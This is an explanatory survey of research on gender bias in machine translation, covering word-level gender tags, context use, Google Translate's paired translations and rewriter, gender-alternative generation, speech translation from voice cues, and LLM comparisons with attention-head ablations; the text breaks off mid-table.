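Take the first sentence of WinoMT, "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The developer is a woman. Suppose the user also knows that the designer is a man. The Spanish translation should then have *la desarrolladora* and *el diseñador*, but no single tag for the whole sentence can express this:

| Information given | Likely words for the two people | Error |
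|---|---|---|
| MALE for the sentence | *el desarrollador*, *el diseñador* | The developer becomes a man |
| FEMALE for the sentence | *la desarrolladora*, *la diseñadora* | The designer becomes a woman |
| Feminine for "developer", masculine for "designer" | *la desarrolladora*, *el diseñador* | None |

A tag for the speaker does not help either, because the speaker is neither of these people.

### A tag for each word

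Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations*, trained systems to use a gender label on every source word. In Latvian, the secretary in "The secretary asked for details" is either *sekretārs* (masculine) or *sekretāre* (feminine). They prepare the training data automatically:

1. A program analyses the Latvian translation and labels each word feminine, masculine, neuter or unknown.
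2. A word-alignment program finds the corresponding English words and copies the labels to them. If the translation has *sekretāre*, "secretary" becomes feminine.
3. The translation system receives each label as eight extra numbers, added to the 512 that represent the English word.
4. A second copy of the training data has only "unknown" labels, and the program also replaces random labels in the first copy with "unknown". The system thus learns to translate without labels too.

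The labels also cover objects. For example, "injury" is labelled feminine if the Latvian translation is *trauma* and masculine if it is *ievainojums*. Because the labels help predict the right word throughout the sentence, the system is more likely to learn to use them.

A new sentence has no Latvian translation from which to copy labels, so a coreference program identifies whom "she" refers to in the English sentence. It labels the word for that person feminine and the other words unknown. This label indicates the person's gender, whereas the training labels indicated the grammatical gender of a Latvian word. The two usually agree for nouns that refer to people, but not always.

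Stafanovičs and colleagues tested the method on WinoMT, with the correct labels and with labels from two coreference programs, by Hugging Face and AllenNLP:

| Gender accuracy | Without labels | Correct labels | Hugging Face labels | AllenNLP labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66.7% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 81.5% |
| French | 48.6% | 81.5% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Russian | 32.3% | 55.9% | 45.4% | 51.4% |
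| Lithuanian | 38.0% | 52.8% | 43.4% | 47.2% |
| Latvian | 27.9% | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.3% |
| Latvian, more training data | 42.0% | 55.1% | 46.2% | 49.9% |

Accuracy rose in every language, by as much as 25.8 points in French with AllenNLP's labels. But even with correct labels, the Latvian system with more training data used feminine forms for only 49.5% of women, up from 19.8% without them.

The coreference programs' mistakes lowered accuracy by 3 to 14 points and brought back stereotyping. In German, correct labels reduced ΔS, the measure of stereotyping, from 14.4 to 1.7, but with AllenNLP's labels it was 11.1. In French, correct labels reduced it from 11.8 to 2.8, but it was 10.1 with AllenNLP's labels and 12.4 with Hugging Face's. Since the same translation systems showed little stereotyping with correct labels, most of the stereotyping seen with the programs' labels probably came from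 the programs themselves.

The labels did little harm to general translation quality. With every label set to "unknown", BLEU differed from the baseline by no more than 0.4 points, and only the fall in Russian was statistically significant. BLEU was much higher with labels taken from the reference translation, at 49.5 instead of 45.4 in German, but those labels reveal part of the correct translation and are not available for a new text.

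### When a tag affects the wrong person

A gender tag on the right word can still affect other words. In 2020, Saunders and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the 388 sentences made the system apply a pronoun's gender to other people too, and they tested whether gender tags would prevent this. They added tags to the fine-tuning sentences in four ways, then tagged only the person the pronoun referred to in each WinoMT sentence.

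In the table below, "spread" is how much more often the other person received the same gender than with the original system, in percentage points. The aim is a value near zero.

| Fine-tuning sentences | German: accuracy | Spread | Spanish: accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original system) | 60.1% | – | 49.6% | – |
| "the trainer finished her work" | 82.3% | 27.4 | 66.3% | 29.7 |
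| "the trainer (F) finished her work" | 81.7% | 26.6 | 69.0% | 26.4 |
| "the trainer (F) finished the work" | 84.1% | 24.2 | 70.9% | 13.2 |
| "the trainer (F) and the choreographer (M) finished the work" | 77.4% | 1.1 | 80.6% | 0.3 |
| "the trainer (F), the choreographer (M)" | 80.6% | 2.0 | 83.1% | 8.7 |

Lattice rescoring kept BLEU within 0.3 points of the baseline for all of these systems.

When the fine-tuning sentences had only one person, the tag affected both people in the test sentences. With the first two kinds of sentence, the other person received the pronoun's gender more often than the person the pronoun referred to. Saunders and colleagues suggest that these systems had learned to apply the gender to whoever came first. The other person comes first in about two-thirds of the WinoMT sentences.

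To reduce the spread, they fine-tuned on sentences about two people of different genders, which almost eliminated it. This also gave much higher accuracy in Spanish, but in German, fine-tuning on the best one-person set gave accuracy 6.7 points higher. The shorter two-person lists gave slightly higher accuracy in both languages, but more spread in Spanish.

The systems trained on sentences about two people learned to follow tags but did not handle gender better without them. When Saunders and colleagues left the tags out of the test sentences, the system trained on full two-person sentences scored 57.5% in German and 47.9% in Spanish, slightly below the original systems. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also says that tagging in general does not in itself remove a system's bias. The two abilities are separate in LLMs as well. Manna and colleagues found that TowerPlus,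 the model that best followed "he" and "she", also had the strongest masculine default, at 89–93% in ambiguous sentences.

Saunders and colleagues also had a program based on the language model RoBERTa assign the tags. Its tags matched the human tags for 84% of the sentences, and it did equally well on pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences. With these tags, the system trained on full two-person sentences reached 79.9% in German and 77.7% in Spanish. Automatic tagging therefore need not add stereotypes, although WinoMT is an easy test of it because each sentence has only one pronoun.

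Tags can also request forms that are neither masculine nor feminine. Saunders and colleagues invented placeholders for neutral endings in Spanish and German, which a user could later replace with a preferred form. The best systems produced these placeholders for 56.5% of the people tagged as neutral in Spanish but only 27.3% in German, perhaps because their training data included few of the occupations with such endings.

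Researchers still use word-level labels, including for measurement. *ConGA* (2026), a set of annotation guidelines for English and Italian, assigns each person in a sentence a number and a gender label so that a program can count how many people of ambiguous gender were given a gender in translation.

### Using the surrounding sentences

In a longer text, the missing cue is often in an earlier sentence. The librarian's gender is unclear in "The librarian is then run over by a car", but the sentence before it may refer to the same person as "him". *MT-GenEval* includes 1,100 English sentences of this kind, each with two preceding sentences. Professional translators judged the output of three commercial systems in 2022 and found that the gender was right in only 50.5% to 61.3% of cases, depending on the system and language, compared with 50% for guessing.

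Training a system on consecutive sentences joined together can help it use such cues. In the MT-GenEval experiments, this raised accuracy from 66.7% to 73.6% in German, from 66.1% to 69.3% in French and from 62.5% to 65.0% in Russian. Adding the filtered training sentences of Choubey and colleagues raised accuracy further, to 77.1% in German and 68.1% in Russian, but did not raise it in French.

Training with context can improve a system's accuracy on gender even if the system has not learned to find the gender cue in that context. *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which training with the previous sentence and information about the speaker improved accuracy on WinoMT by 5%. WinoMT sentences have no previous sentence or known speaker, so the gain must have come from something else. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that the extra text may act as a regulariser,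 which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024), in *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, examined who benefits from context. They used the MT-GenEval sentences to compare systems that translate each sentence alone with systems that also take the previous sentence as input. For each sentence, they checked whether the system gave a higher probability to the correct translation or to a copy of it with the opposite gender.

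| People in the test | German: without context | With context | French: without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 92.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 96.4% |
| All women | 16.4% | 47.1% | 14.2% | 42.1% |
| Women in stereotypically female jobs | 17.3% | 56.0% | 21.3% | 49.3% |
| Women in stereotypically male jobs | 18.0% | 40.0% | 8.7% | 30.9% |

Context improved the translations for women in both kinds of job, but more so for those in stereotypically female jobs. The gap between the two groups of women grew from less than one point to 16 in German, and from 12.6 to 18.5 in French. Even with context, the systems preferred the masculine translation for more than half of the women. Producing the right form was harder still. When the German system wrote its own translations, context raised the share of women for whom it used correct feminine forms without any masculine ones from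 4.9% to 22.9%.

Gete and Etchegoyhen then tested context that contains no gender cue. They translated Basque sentences from parliamentary debates into Spanish, using sentences where only the Spanish text showed the person's gender. Neither system could see that text, so the previous Basque sentence should have made no difference.

| Basque-Spanish system | Masculine cases correct | Feminine cases correct |
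|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 90% | 10% |
| With the previous sentence from the debate | 98% | 2% |
| With a sentence from a TED talk instead | 88% | 12% |

Overall accuracy was 50% in all three cases, so it does not reflect the change in the system's choices. With the real context, the system chose the masculine form almost every time. Gete and Etchegoyhen suggest that the previous sentence identified the text as parliamentary, a kind of text in which masculine forms are more common. The unrelated TED sentences support this explanation, because they also lacked gender cues but did not strengthen the masculine default. The study tested only one preceding sentence and one type of network, so the effect may differ in systems that read whole documents.

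## What can be done when the source does not say the gender?

Context and tags help only if the gender is available from somewhere, and often it isn't. If a user types only "The doctor had been busy" into a translation website, *el doctor* and *la doctora* are both correct in Spanish, so there is no single correct gender against which to measure accuracy.

Developers have tried showing users both a masculine and a feminine translation, writing a translation that leaves the gender open, and asking users what they mean. Researchers evaluate systems that show both translations by recall and precision instead of accuracy. Recall is the share of ambiguous sentences for which the system offers alternatives. Precision is the share of its offers that were appropriate. A system that always offered two versions would have perfect recall, but it would lose precision by offering a masculine translation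 of sentences such as "She is a boss".

### Two translations in Google Translate

For years Google Translate gave one translation per query, even when both a masculine and a feminine form were possible. In *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, Kuczmarski (2018) announced that the website would now show both forms for single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, and for phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English. Turkish uses the same pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she", and Google had been translating *o bir doktor* as "he is a doctor" but using "she" in the equivalent sentence about a nurse.

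Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes how the Turkish system worked:

1. A classifier predicts whether the Turkish text leaves the gender open. A list of pronouns would not be enough, because Turkish often omits them. *Biliyor mu?* can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" Google trained the classifier on thousands of examples that people had labelled.
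2. If the text is ambiguous, the system translates it twice, once with a marker requesting a masculine translation and once with a marker requesting a feminine one. Google taught the system these markers by dividing its training data into sentence pairs with masculine words, feminine words and neither.
3. A final check confirms that each translation has the requested gender and that the two differ in nothing else. If they fail the check, the user sees only the default translation.

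Google estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous in this way.

The final check rejected pairs of translations that differed in more than gender. If one translation was "He is a good doctor" and the other "She is a fine doctor", the user saw only one. Such differences were common because the system had learned masculine and feminine translations from different data. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, reports that the design failed to show both translations for up to 40% of eligible queries. Each additional source language also needed its own classifier, which took a lot of data to train.

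Google reused the 2018 design for English to Spanish, but for translation into English it switched to a system that translates once and then edits the result. If a Finnish sentence comes out as "He is a good doctor", a second network, the rewriter, changes it to "She is a good doctor", and a check again confirms that only the gender differs. The two versions now rarely differ in other ways because one is an edited copy of the other. Translation from languages like Finnish also no longer needs a classifier for the source text.

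The rewriter's training data required no translations, because a program made it by swapping the pronouns in a large collection of English sentences. Where a pronoun had two possible counterparts, such as "him" and "his" for "her", a language model picked the one that suited the sentence. Google trained a small network on millions of the resulting pairs, from masculine to feminine and the reverse, and the network produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

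To compare the designs, Google measured how often a system chose a gender that the source did not specify. If *b*<sub>old</sub> is that share for the original system and *b*<sub>new</sub> the share for the new one, then

bias reduction = (*b*<sub>old</sub> − *b*<sub>new</sub>) / *b*<sub>old</sub>

A fall from 90% to 45% is therefore a bias reduction of 50%. For Turkish, the 2018 design achieved 60% and the rewriter 95%. Out of every 100 sentences where the original system had picked a gender without any basis, about 40 still had that problem in 2018 and about 5 in 2020. The reduction was at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. When the system showed two translations, it was right to do so 97% of the time on average. Google reported these figures itself, and its post does not describe the test sentences.

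### Rewriting Arabic, and rewriting English without gender

Google's rewriter mainly had to change English pronouns. In Arabic, nouns, adjectives and verbs can also show a person's gender, so a rewriter has to change their endings as well. Habash, Bouamor and Chung (2019), in *Automatic Gender Identification and Reinflection in Arabic*, built a rewriter for sentences in which speakers refer to themselves. For example, "I am a doctor" is *ana ṭabīb* for a man and *ana ṭabība* for a woman. One component identifies the gender of the Arabic sentence, and another rewrites it in the opposite gender if necessary. They added the rewriter to an existing English-Arabic translation system without changing that system. BLEU rose by 8% of its previous value for women speakers and by 5.3% for men.

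Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor (2022) extended the method to the listener in *User-Centric Gender Rewriting*. "I" and "you" can each be masculine or feminine, so a sentence with both has up to four versions. They scored the rewriter's edits with F0.5, a combination of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) that gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

This weighting suits a rewriter, because an unnecessary edit can spoil a correct translation. Their system scored 88.4 out of 100. On sentences where only the speaker's gender mattered, it scored about three points higher than earlier systems.

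A rewriter can also remove gender from a translation. In *They, Them, Theirs*, Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) did this for English by replacing "he" and "she" with singular "they". Verbs whose subject is the replaced pronoun often have to change too, so "She is busy and her brother is away" becomes "They are busy and their brother is away". Sun and colleagues wrote a program that makes these changes by rule, and used its output to train a neural network. On 500 test sentences, both methods got fewer than 1% of the words wrong. Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov (2021) took a similar approach in *NeuTral Rewriter* and reported error rates below 0.18%.

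These error rates are low partly because most words in a sentence stay the same. In a 20-word sentence where one pronoun and one verb need to change, a program that changed nothing would have an error rate of only 10%. Both rewriters did very well even by that standard.

But they only help with translation into English. A German or Spanish translation usually needs rephrasing to avoid gender, for example by writing about "the medical staff" instead of "the doctors". In more recent work, researchers mostly prompt LLMs to do this.

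### When a sentence has several people

A masculine and a feminine version of the whole sentence are enough for one person. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has two people whose gender is unknown, and therefore four possible Spanish translations:

- *El secretario estaba enojado con el jefe* (two men)
- *El secretario estaba enojado con la jefa* (a male secretary and a female boss)
- *La secretaria estaba enojada con el jefe* (a female secretary and a male boss)
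- *La secretaria estaba enojada con la jefa* (two women)

When a text mentions two people, a system that offers one all-masculine and one all-feminine translation leaves out both versions in which one person is a man and the other a woman. In February 2025, Google Translate still stereotyped both people in the Finnish text about a doctor and a nurse, almost five years after it began offering paired translations from Finnish.

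Each additional person doubles the number of versions, so *n* people give 2<sup>*n*</sup>. If every person can also have a neutral form, there are 3<sup>*n*</sup>. A system can avoid listing them all by writing one translation and offering a choice for each person:

| People of unknown gender | Masculine and feminine versions | Versions with a neutral form too | Options if the user chooses for each person |
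|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 4 or 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 6 or 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 10 or 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 20 or 30 |

*Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, a paper by researchers at Apple and the University of Southern California, presents a system that does this for masculine and feminine forms. It writes the example as

(*El secretario* / *La secretaria*) *estaba* (*enojado* / *enojada*) *con* (*el jefe* / *la jefa*)

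Choosing each of the three forms independently would give eight possible sentences, four of them ungrammatical, such as *El secretario estaba enojada con el jefe*. The system therefore links each pair of forms to a person in the English sentence, the first two pairs to the secretary and the third to the boss. When the user makes the secretary a woman, *La secretaria* and *enojada* appear together.

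The system learns to write both forms side by side, with special markers around and between them. To learn the links, it uses attention, the mechanism by which the decoder gives weight to particular source words. The team trained one attention head to give most of its weight to the right person whenever the decoder writes the marker between two forms. The training error is

*L* = *L*<sub>translation</sub> − (*λ*/*k*) Σ<sub>i</sub> log *P*(*m*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>)

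Here *k* is the number of pairs of forms, *m*<sub>i</sub> is the position of the marker in pair *i*, *a*<sub>i</sub> is the English word for the person it belongs to, and *P* is the weight the attention head gives that word. The constant *λ* sets how much the links count compared with the translation. If the head puts a weight of 0.9 on "secretary", the penalty for that pair is −log 0.9 = 0.11, compared with 2.30 at a weight of 0.1.

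The team had about 50,000 annotated sentence pairs for each of five languages, too few for good results, so they automatically added alternatives to ordinary training data. One program finds the people in the English sentence whose gender is unknown. A translation system then turns the existing translation into an all-masculine and an all-feminine version, using Saunders and Byrne's lattice rescoring so that only gender can change. Comparing the two versions shows which words differ, and another program links those words to people.

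The table compares the resulting system with an ordinary one. The gender gap is the difference between the BLEU scores of the masculine and feminine versions, each measured against a reference of the same gender.

| Target language | Precision of offers | Recall of offers | Gender gap: ordinary system | With alternatives | General BLEU: ordinary system | With alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
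| German | 86.7% | 87.5% | 8.6 | 0.8 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Spanish | 94.3% | 92.0% | 10.4 | 1.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| French | 87.3% | 86.7% | 8.1 | 0.8 | 46.3 | 45.8 |
| Portuguese | 92.2% | 94.4% | 12.5 | 1.1 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Russian | 80.7% | 77.2% | 5.3 | 1.5 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Italian | 93.7% | 89.4% | 11.6 | 3.2 | 27.9 | 27.6 |

The system usually offered alternatives when it should have, and general quality fell by at most 0.7 points. The system worked almost as well in Italian, for which the team had no annotated examples. Recall was 54.5% in Russian and 67.8% in French when the system used only the 50,000 annotated pairs, without the automatically added ones.

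The alternatives themselves were less reliable. Between 91% and 95% of the pairs had the correct link, but only 38% to 62% of them matched a pair in the reference translation. Some of the mismatches are probably harmless, since a system may use a different word for "boss" than the reference. When the team's data-preparation program edited the reference translation, which kept the wording the same, 79% to 88% of the pairs matched.

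The same program also did better than GATE, a whole-sentence rewriter that Rarrick and colleagues published in 2023. When rewriting masculine Spanish translations as feminine, GATE had a precision of 95%, a recall of 40% and an F0.5 of 0.75. The newer program had a lower precision (89.6%) but a much higher recall (69.2%), which raised the F0.5 to 0.85. In French, the F0.5 rose from 0.62 to 0.85.

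Someone who doesn't speak Spanish may not know the difference between *el jefe* and *la jefa*. Fairslator, another translation tool, settles the ambiguity by asking users simple questions they can answer without knowing the target language. Its developer considered its performance similar to Google's on simple sentences and better on complex ones, but had not fully evaluated it.

### Inferring gender from the speaker's voice

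Choosing between alternatives is impractical in a live conversation because the listener needs one translation immediately. But in speech, the speaker's voice can be a cue to gender that text lacks. "I went" is the same for everyone in English, while in Hindi a man says *gaya* and a woman says *gayi*.

In September 2026, a team led by Chandresh Kumar Maurya at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Indore presented HGAST (Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation). It corrects the output of existing systems that translate English speech into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati, so nobody has to retrain them. Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026) lists four steps:

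1. HGAST detects the speaker's gender from the voice.
2. It examines the structure of the sentence to find the verb form that this gender requires.
3. A language model, restricted to verified substitutions, replaces the wrong words.
4. A final check confirms that the meaning, grammar and structure of the sentence have not changed.

Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) reports accuracy for female speakers of up to 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi. How much HGAST contributed depends on how accurate the translations were without it. The results for men matter just as much, since a tool that made every verb feminine would also be 100% accurate for women.

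Systems that translate speech directly, without first transcribing it, can learn on their own to use the voice as a cue to the speaker's gender. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied how two types of these systems do this when translating TED talks from English into Spanish, French and Italian. The better type used the correct gender for 77–81% of the words about the speaker that should be feminine and 91–94% of those that should be masculine, compared with 39–50% and 73–77% for the other type.

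They replaced the encoder's output with zeros to find out what the decoder would choose without the audio. For "become" in "I have become a student", the better system then assigned a probability of 85% to the masculine Italian *diventato*. With the recording of a woman, it assigned 99% to the feminine *diventata*, so the voice had overridden a strong masculine default.

Conti and colleagues then masked small parts of the recordings to see which ones changed the gender of the translation. In the better system, "I" was the word that mattered most in 36–46% of the cases where the gender changed, more often than any other word. "I" has no gender in writing, but a spoken "I" carries the sound of the speaker's voice, which the system can use much as a text system uses "she". The resonances that distinguish vowels mattered more than pitch, which earlier researchers had assumed was the main cue.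 Masking changed the gender of 52–67% of the feminine words but only 19–25% of the masculine ones, which suggests that the system needs evidence to produce a feminine form and otherwise uses the masculine.

Conti and colleagues do not recommend that systems infer gender from the speaker's voice, although doing so made their better system accurate. It risks equating gender with sex and can harm people whose voices do not match expectations. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* raises the same concern about transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. A tool like HGAST could make matters worse for them, because if it classifies a woman's voice as male, it may change a correct feminine verb to a masculine one.

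The alternative is to give the system the speaker's gender, as Vanmassenhove and colleagues did for text in 2018. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* did this for speech, using the pronouns in the online profiles of 2,294 TED speakers. The researchers trained one system with a gender tag and fine-tuned separate systems for men and women. Accuracy on gendered words rose by up to 30 points, with no loss of general quality. The best systems used the gender they were given even when the voice suggested another. The researchers had to leave out the few speakers who used "they" because the reference translations had no consistent neutral forms.

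A system can also offer both approaches. In *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025), researchers at Microsoft used LLMs to correct the speaker's gender in training translations, then fine-tuned a speech translation system on the corrected versions. The system can infer gender from the voice, but it also has a mode for situations where it should not.

Liu, Mitra and colleagues (*Voice or Stereotype*, 2026) take the opposite view, that a system should treat speakers as the gender they sound like. They tested whether five general speech models, including GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5, do this. They wrote 90 passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin that don't reveal the speaker's gender, on topics that are stereotypically masculine, stereotypically feminine or neutral. A synthetic male voice and a synthetic female voice read each passage, and the models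 had to state the speaker's gender in one word.

In all five models, the topic influenced the answer. Moving the topic one step from masculine to neutral, or from neutral to feminine, multiplied the odds of the answer "female" by 1.7 to 24, depending on the model. If a model otherwise answers "female" 20% of the time, a factor of 1.7 raises this to 30%, and a factor of 24 raises it to 86%. The worst model misidentified the gender of about 2% of the speakers when voice and topic matched, and about 90% when they conflicted. In English, it answered "female" every time a man talked about nurseries. The test did not involve translation into a language that marks the speaker's gender, but a model that ignores the voice like this would probably also use feminine verbs for that man in Hindi.

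## Do large language models translate gender more accurately than dedicated systems?

LLMs now produce the best machine translations overall, but in tests published in 2025 and 2026 they did not consistently translate gender more accurately than dedicated systems. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, used the pronouns "he" and "she" less reliably than the better dedicated systems. The best LLM tuned for translation used them far more reliably. Almost every model still favored masculine forms when the source did not specify gender.

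### Following the pronoun, and choosing without one

Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, introduced minimal pair accuracy because a system can give a person the right gender without using the pronoun at all. One of their WinoMT pairs is:

- The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books.
- The analyst consulted with the librarian because he knows a lot about books.

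For the pair to count, "the librarian" must be *la bibliotecaria* in the first Italian translation and *il bibliotecario* in the second. Four imaginary systems would score as follows:

| Imaginary system | With "she" | With "he" | Gender accuracy | Minimal pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes everyone masculine | wrong | right | 50% | 0% |
| Follows the stereotype that librarians are women | right | wrong | 50% | 0% |
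| Tosses a coin each time | either | either | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the pronoun | right | right | 100% | 100% |

The first three systems ignore the pronoun but still get half the sentences right. Tossing a coin gets a quarter of the pairs right because both tosses are correct one time in four. A score below 25% therefore suggests that a system usually writes the same form whichever pronoun it receives.

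The second measure, prior bias, is the split between masculine and feminine forms in translations of a third version of each sentence, which has "they" in place of "he" or "she". It excludes translations in which the analysis program finds no gender. A translator could sometimes respond to "they" with a gender-neutral form, but *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (2025) found that only a handful of systems did so.

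### Three language models and three dedicated systems

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to three LLMs translating from English into Italian and compared them with the dedicated systems from the 2025 paper. Llama2 is a general-purpose base model, TowerBase is Llama2 after further training on single-language text and translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning on translation tasks. All three have 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while NLLB-200, one of the dedicated systems, has 0.6 billion.

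| System | Gender accuracy | For men | For women | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine forms without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |
| OPUS-MT (dedicated) | 42.6% | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% | – |
| NLLB-200 (dedicated) | 57.0% | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% | – |
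| mBART (dedicated) | 60.9% | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | – |

Llama2 rarely adjusted its translation to the pronoun. Its accuracy was 64.8% on pro-stereotypical sentences and 40.1% on anti-stereotypical ones, but it translated both correctly in only 13.1% of the pairs that combine one of each. It therefore got exactly one right in about 79% of pairs (64.8 + 40.1 − 2 × 13.1). The same calculation gives about 54% for mBART.

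TowerInstruct and mBART differed by only 1.8 points in minimal pair accuracy, which could easily be due to chance. mBART was more accurate for men and TowerInstruct for women, including women in stereotypically male jobs, where it scored 40.9% against mBART's 35.9%. Llama2 did much worse than NLLB-200 despite having more than ten times as many parameters, so greater size alone evidently did not help. Sant and colleagues had also found more gender bias in base LLMs than in dedicated systems in a 2024 comparison.

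### What instruction tuning changed

Instruction tuning raised accuracy for women from about 23% to 52% but lowered accuracy for men from 78.4% to 72.9%. Manna and colleagues call this a redistribution rather than a uniform improvement. Part of the fall for men may come from the analysis, because translations in which the analysis program found no gender count as errors, and their share rose from 10.3% to 12.8%.

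The gain in feminine accuracy and loss in masculine accuracy cannot be due only to a model using more feminine forms everywhere, although that would produce the same pattern. In the prior bias figures, TowerInstruct used feminine forms for about 25% of people when the pronoun was "they" and 52% when it was "she", roughly double the share. In Llama2, the share rose only from about 15% to 23%.

TowerInstruct also did better on stereotypically male jobs, for which Llama2 hardly ever produced the feminine form, such as *la meccanica* for a female mechanic. Llama2 could produce both forms of the nouns for stereotypically female jobs, so these made up 73.4% of the pairs it got right. TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost equally between the two kinds of job.

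TowerBase had extra training on translations but did no better than Llama2. To find out why, the team measured how much weight each attention head gave to the pronoun. When Llama2 wrote a feminine occupation, two heads in its middle layers gave the pronoun weights of 0.11 and 0.12. These weights had already risen to 0.17 and 0.16 in TowerBase, and were 0.19 and 0.16 in TowerInstruct.

TowerBase therefore seems to have become better at locating the pronoun, while only TowerInstruct made good use of it in the translation. This evidence is correlational and covers only pairs that the models translated correctly. In those pairs, the same heads gave the pronoun a weight of at most 0.04 when the models were translating the word for the other person. That is some evidence that the models were not simply applying "she" to everyone in the sentence, which Naik and colleagues suspected their fine-tuned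 systems of doing.

### Better use of pronouns with the same default

In the March 2026 paper, the model that used pronouns best also had the weakest masculine default, so instruction tuning appeared to improve pronoun use and weaken the default. Manna and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with more models and three more languages. They added Gemma2, a 9-billion-parameter base model, and GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, which are built on Gemma2 and tuned for translation.

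| Minimal pair accuracy | Italian | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 12.9% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3% | 43.6% | 37.9% | 46.5% |
| Gemma2 | 10.2% | 20.4% | 10.4% | 23.9% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% | 72.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% | 87.0% | 70.5% | 79.9% |

| Masculine forms without a cue | Italian | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
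| Llama2 | 85.8% | 85.6% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 76.3% | 77.7% | 73.3% | 77.2% |
| Gemma2 | 85.7% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 86.1% |
| GemmaX2 | 78.1% | 73.4% | 73.0% | 69.1% |
| TowerPlus | 89.1% | 92.8% | 90.6% | 89.4% |

TowerPlus scored 64.3% in Italian, against 38.5% for mBART on essentially the same test, which is the clearest lead for an LLM in any of these studies. The comparison is uneven, since mBART dates from 2020, and TowerPlus still failed on more than a third of the Italian pairs. Gaps of a few points mean little, because TowerInstruct's Italian score was 36.7% in one paper and 33.3% in the other.

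Instruction tuning can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to default to masculine forms when there is no gender cue. GemmaX2 and TowerPlus started from the same base model, but tuning weakened this default in GemmaX2 and strengthened it in TowerPlus. Neither paper identifies which part of the tuning caused the difference.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a model can get better at using pronouns and keep its default. Suppose that with "they", a model gives the feminine form of an occupation a probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. The word "she" multiplies those odds by some factor:

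| Effect of "she" | Odds of the feminine form | Probability | Form the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the odds by 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% | masculine |
| Multiplies the odds by 50 | 50 to 9 | 85% | feminine |

With "they", the odds of a feminine form stay at 1 to 9 whether the factor is 3 or 50, so the model writes the masculine form. It also does so with "he". Tuning that raises the factor from 3 to 50 therefore lets the model translate both sentences in the pair correctly, but it doesn't change the default. Translation examples could plausibly have this effect, because good examples strengthen the link between "she" and feminine forms, while examples without a cue may still contain mostly masculine forms.

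### Switching off attention heads

If this account is right, a model needs the pronoun to write a feminine form but can write a masculine one without it. Manna and colleagues tested this in the three tuned models by disabling the attention heads that give the pronoun the most weight:

1. They ranked the heads by the weight each gave the pronoun while the model wrote the article and noun for the person, as in *la bibliotecaria*. They made separate rankings for "she" and "he", using only pairs that the model had translated correctly.
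2. They set the output of the top head to zero, then the top two, and so on up to 20.
3. Each time, they compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, such as *il* and *la*, at the point where the model has to write one of them.
4. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the same number of heads chosen at random.

They left out German because its articles do not identify gender reliably. *Der*, for example, is masculine in some grammatical cases and feminine in others. In the other three languages, the article and noun agreed in 97–100% of the translations, so the article is a good indicator of the noun's gender.

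The next table gives the share of cases in which the model switched from the right gender to the wrong one. The number of heads is the point beyond which removing more made little difference.

| Model and language | Heads switched off | Feminine forms that became masculine | Masculine forms that became feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct, Italian | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| TowerInstruct, French | 5 of 1,024 | 79.1% | 4.3% |
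| TowerInstruct, Spanish | 6 of 1,024 | 74.7% | 6.2% |
| GemmaX2, Italian | 12 of 672 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| GemmaX2, French | 17 of 672 | 51.9% | 8.1% |
| GemmaX2, Spanish | 17 of 672 | 51.1% | 5.0% |
| TowerPlus, Italian | 7 of 672 | 27.2% | 0.6% |
| TowerPlus, French | 16 of 672 | 27.8% | 1.4% |
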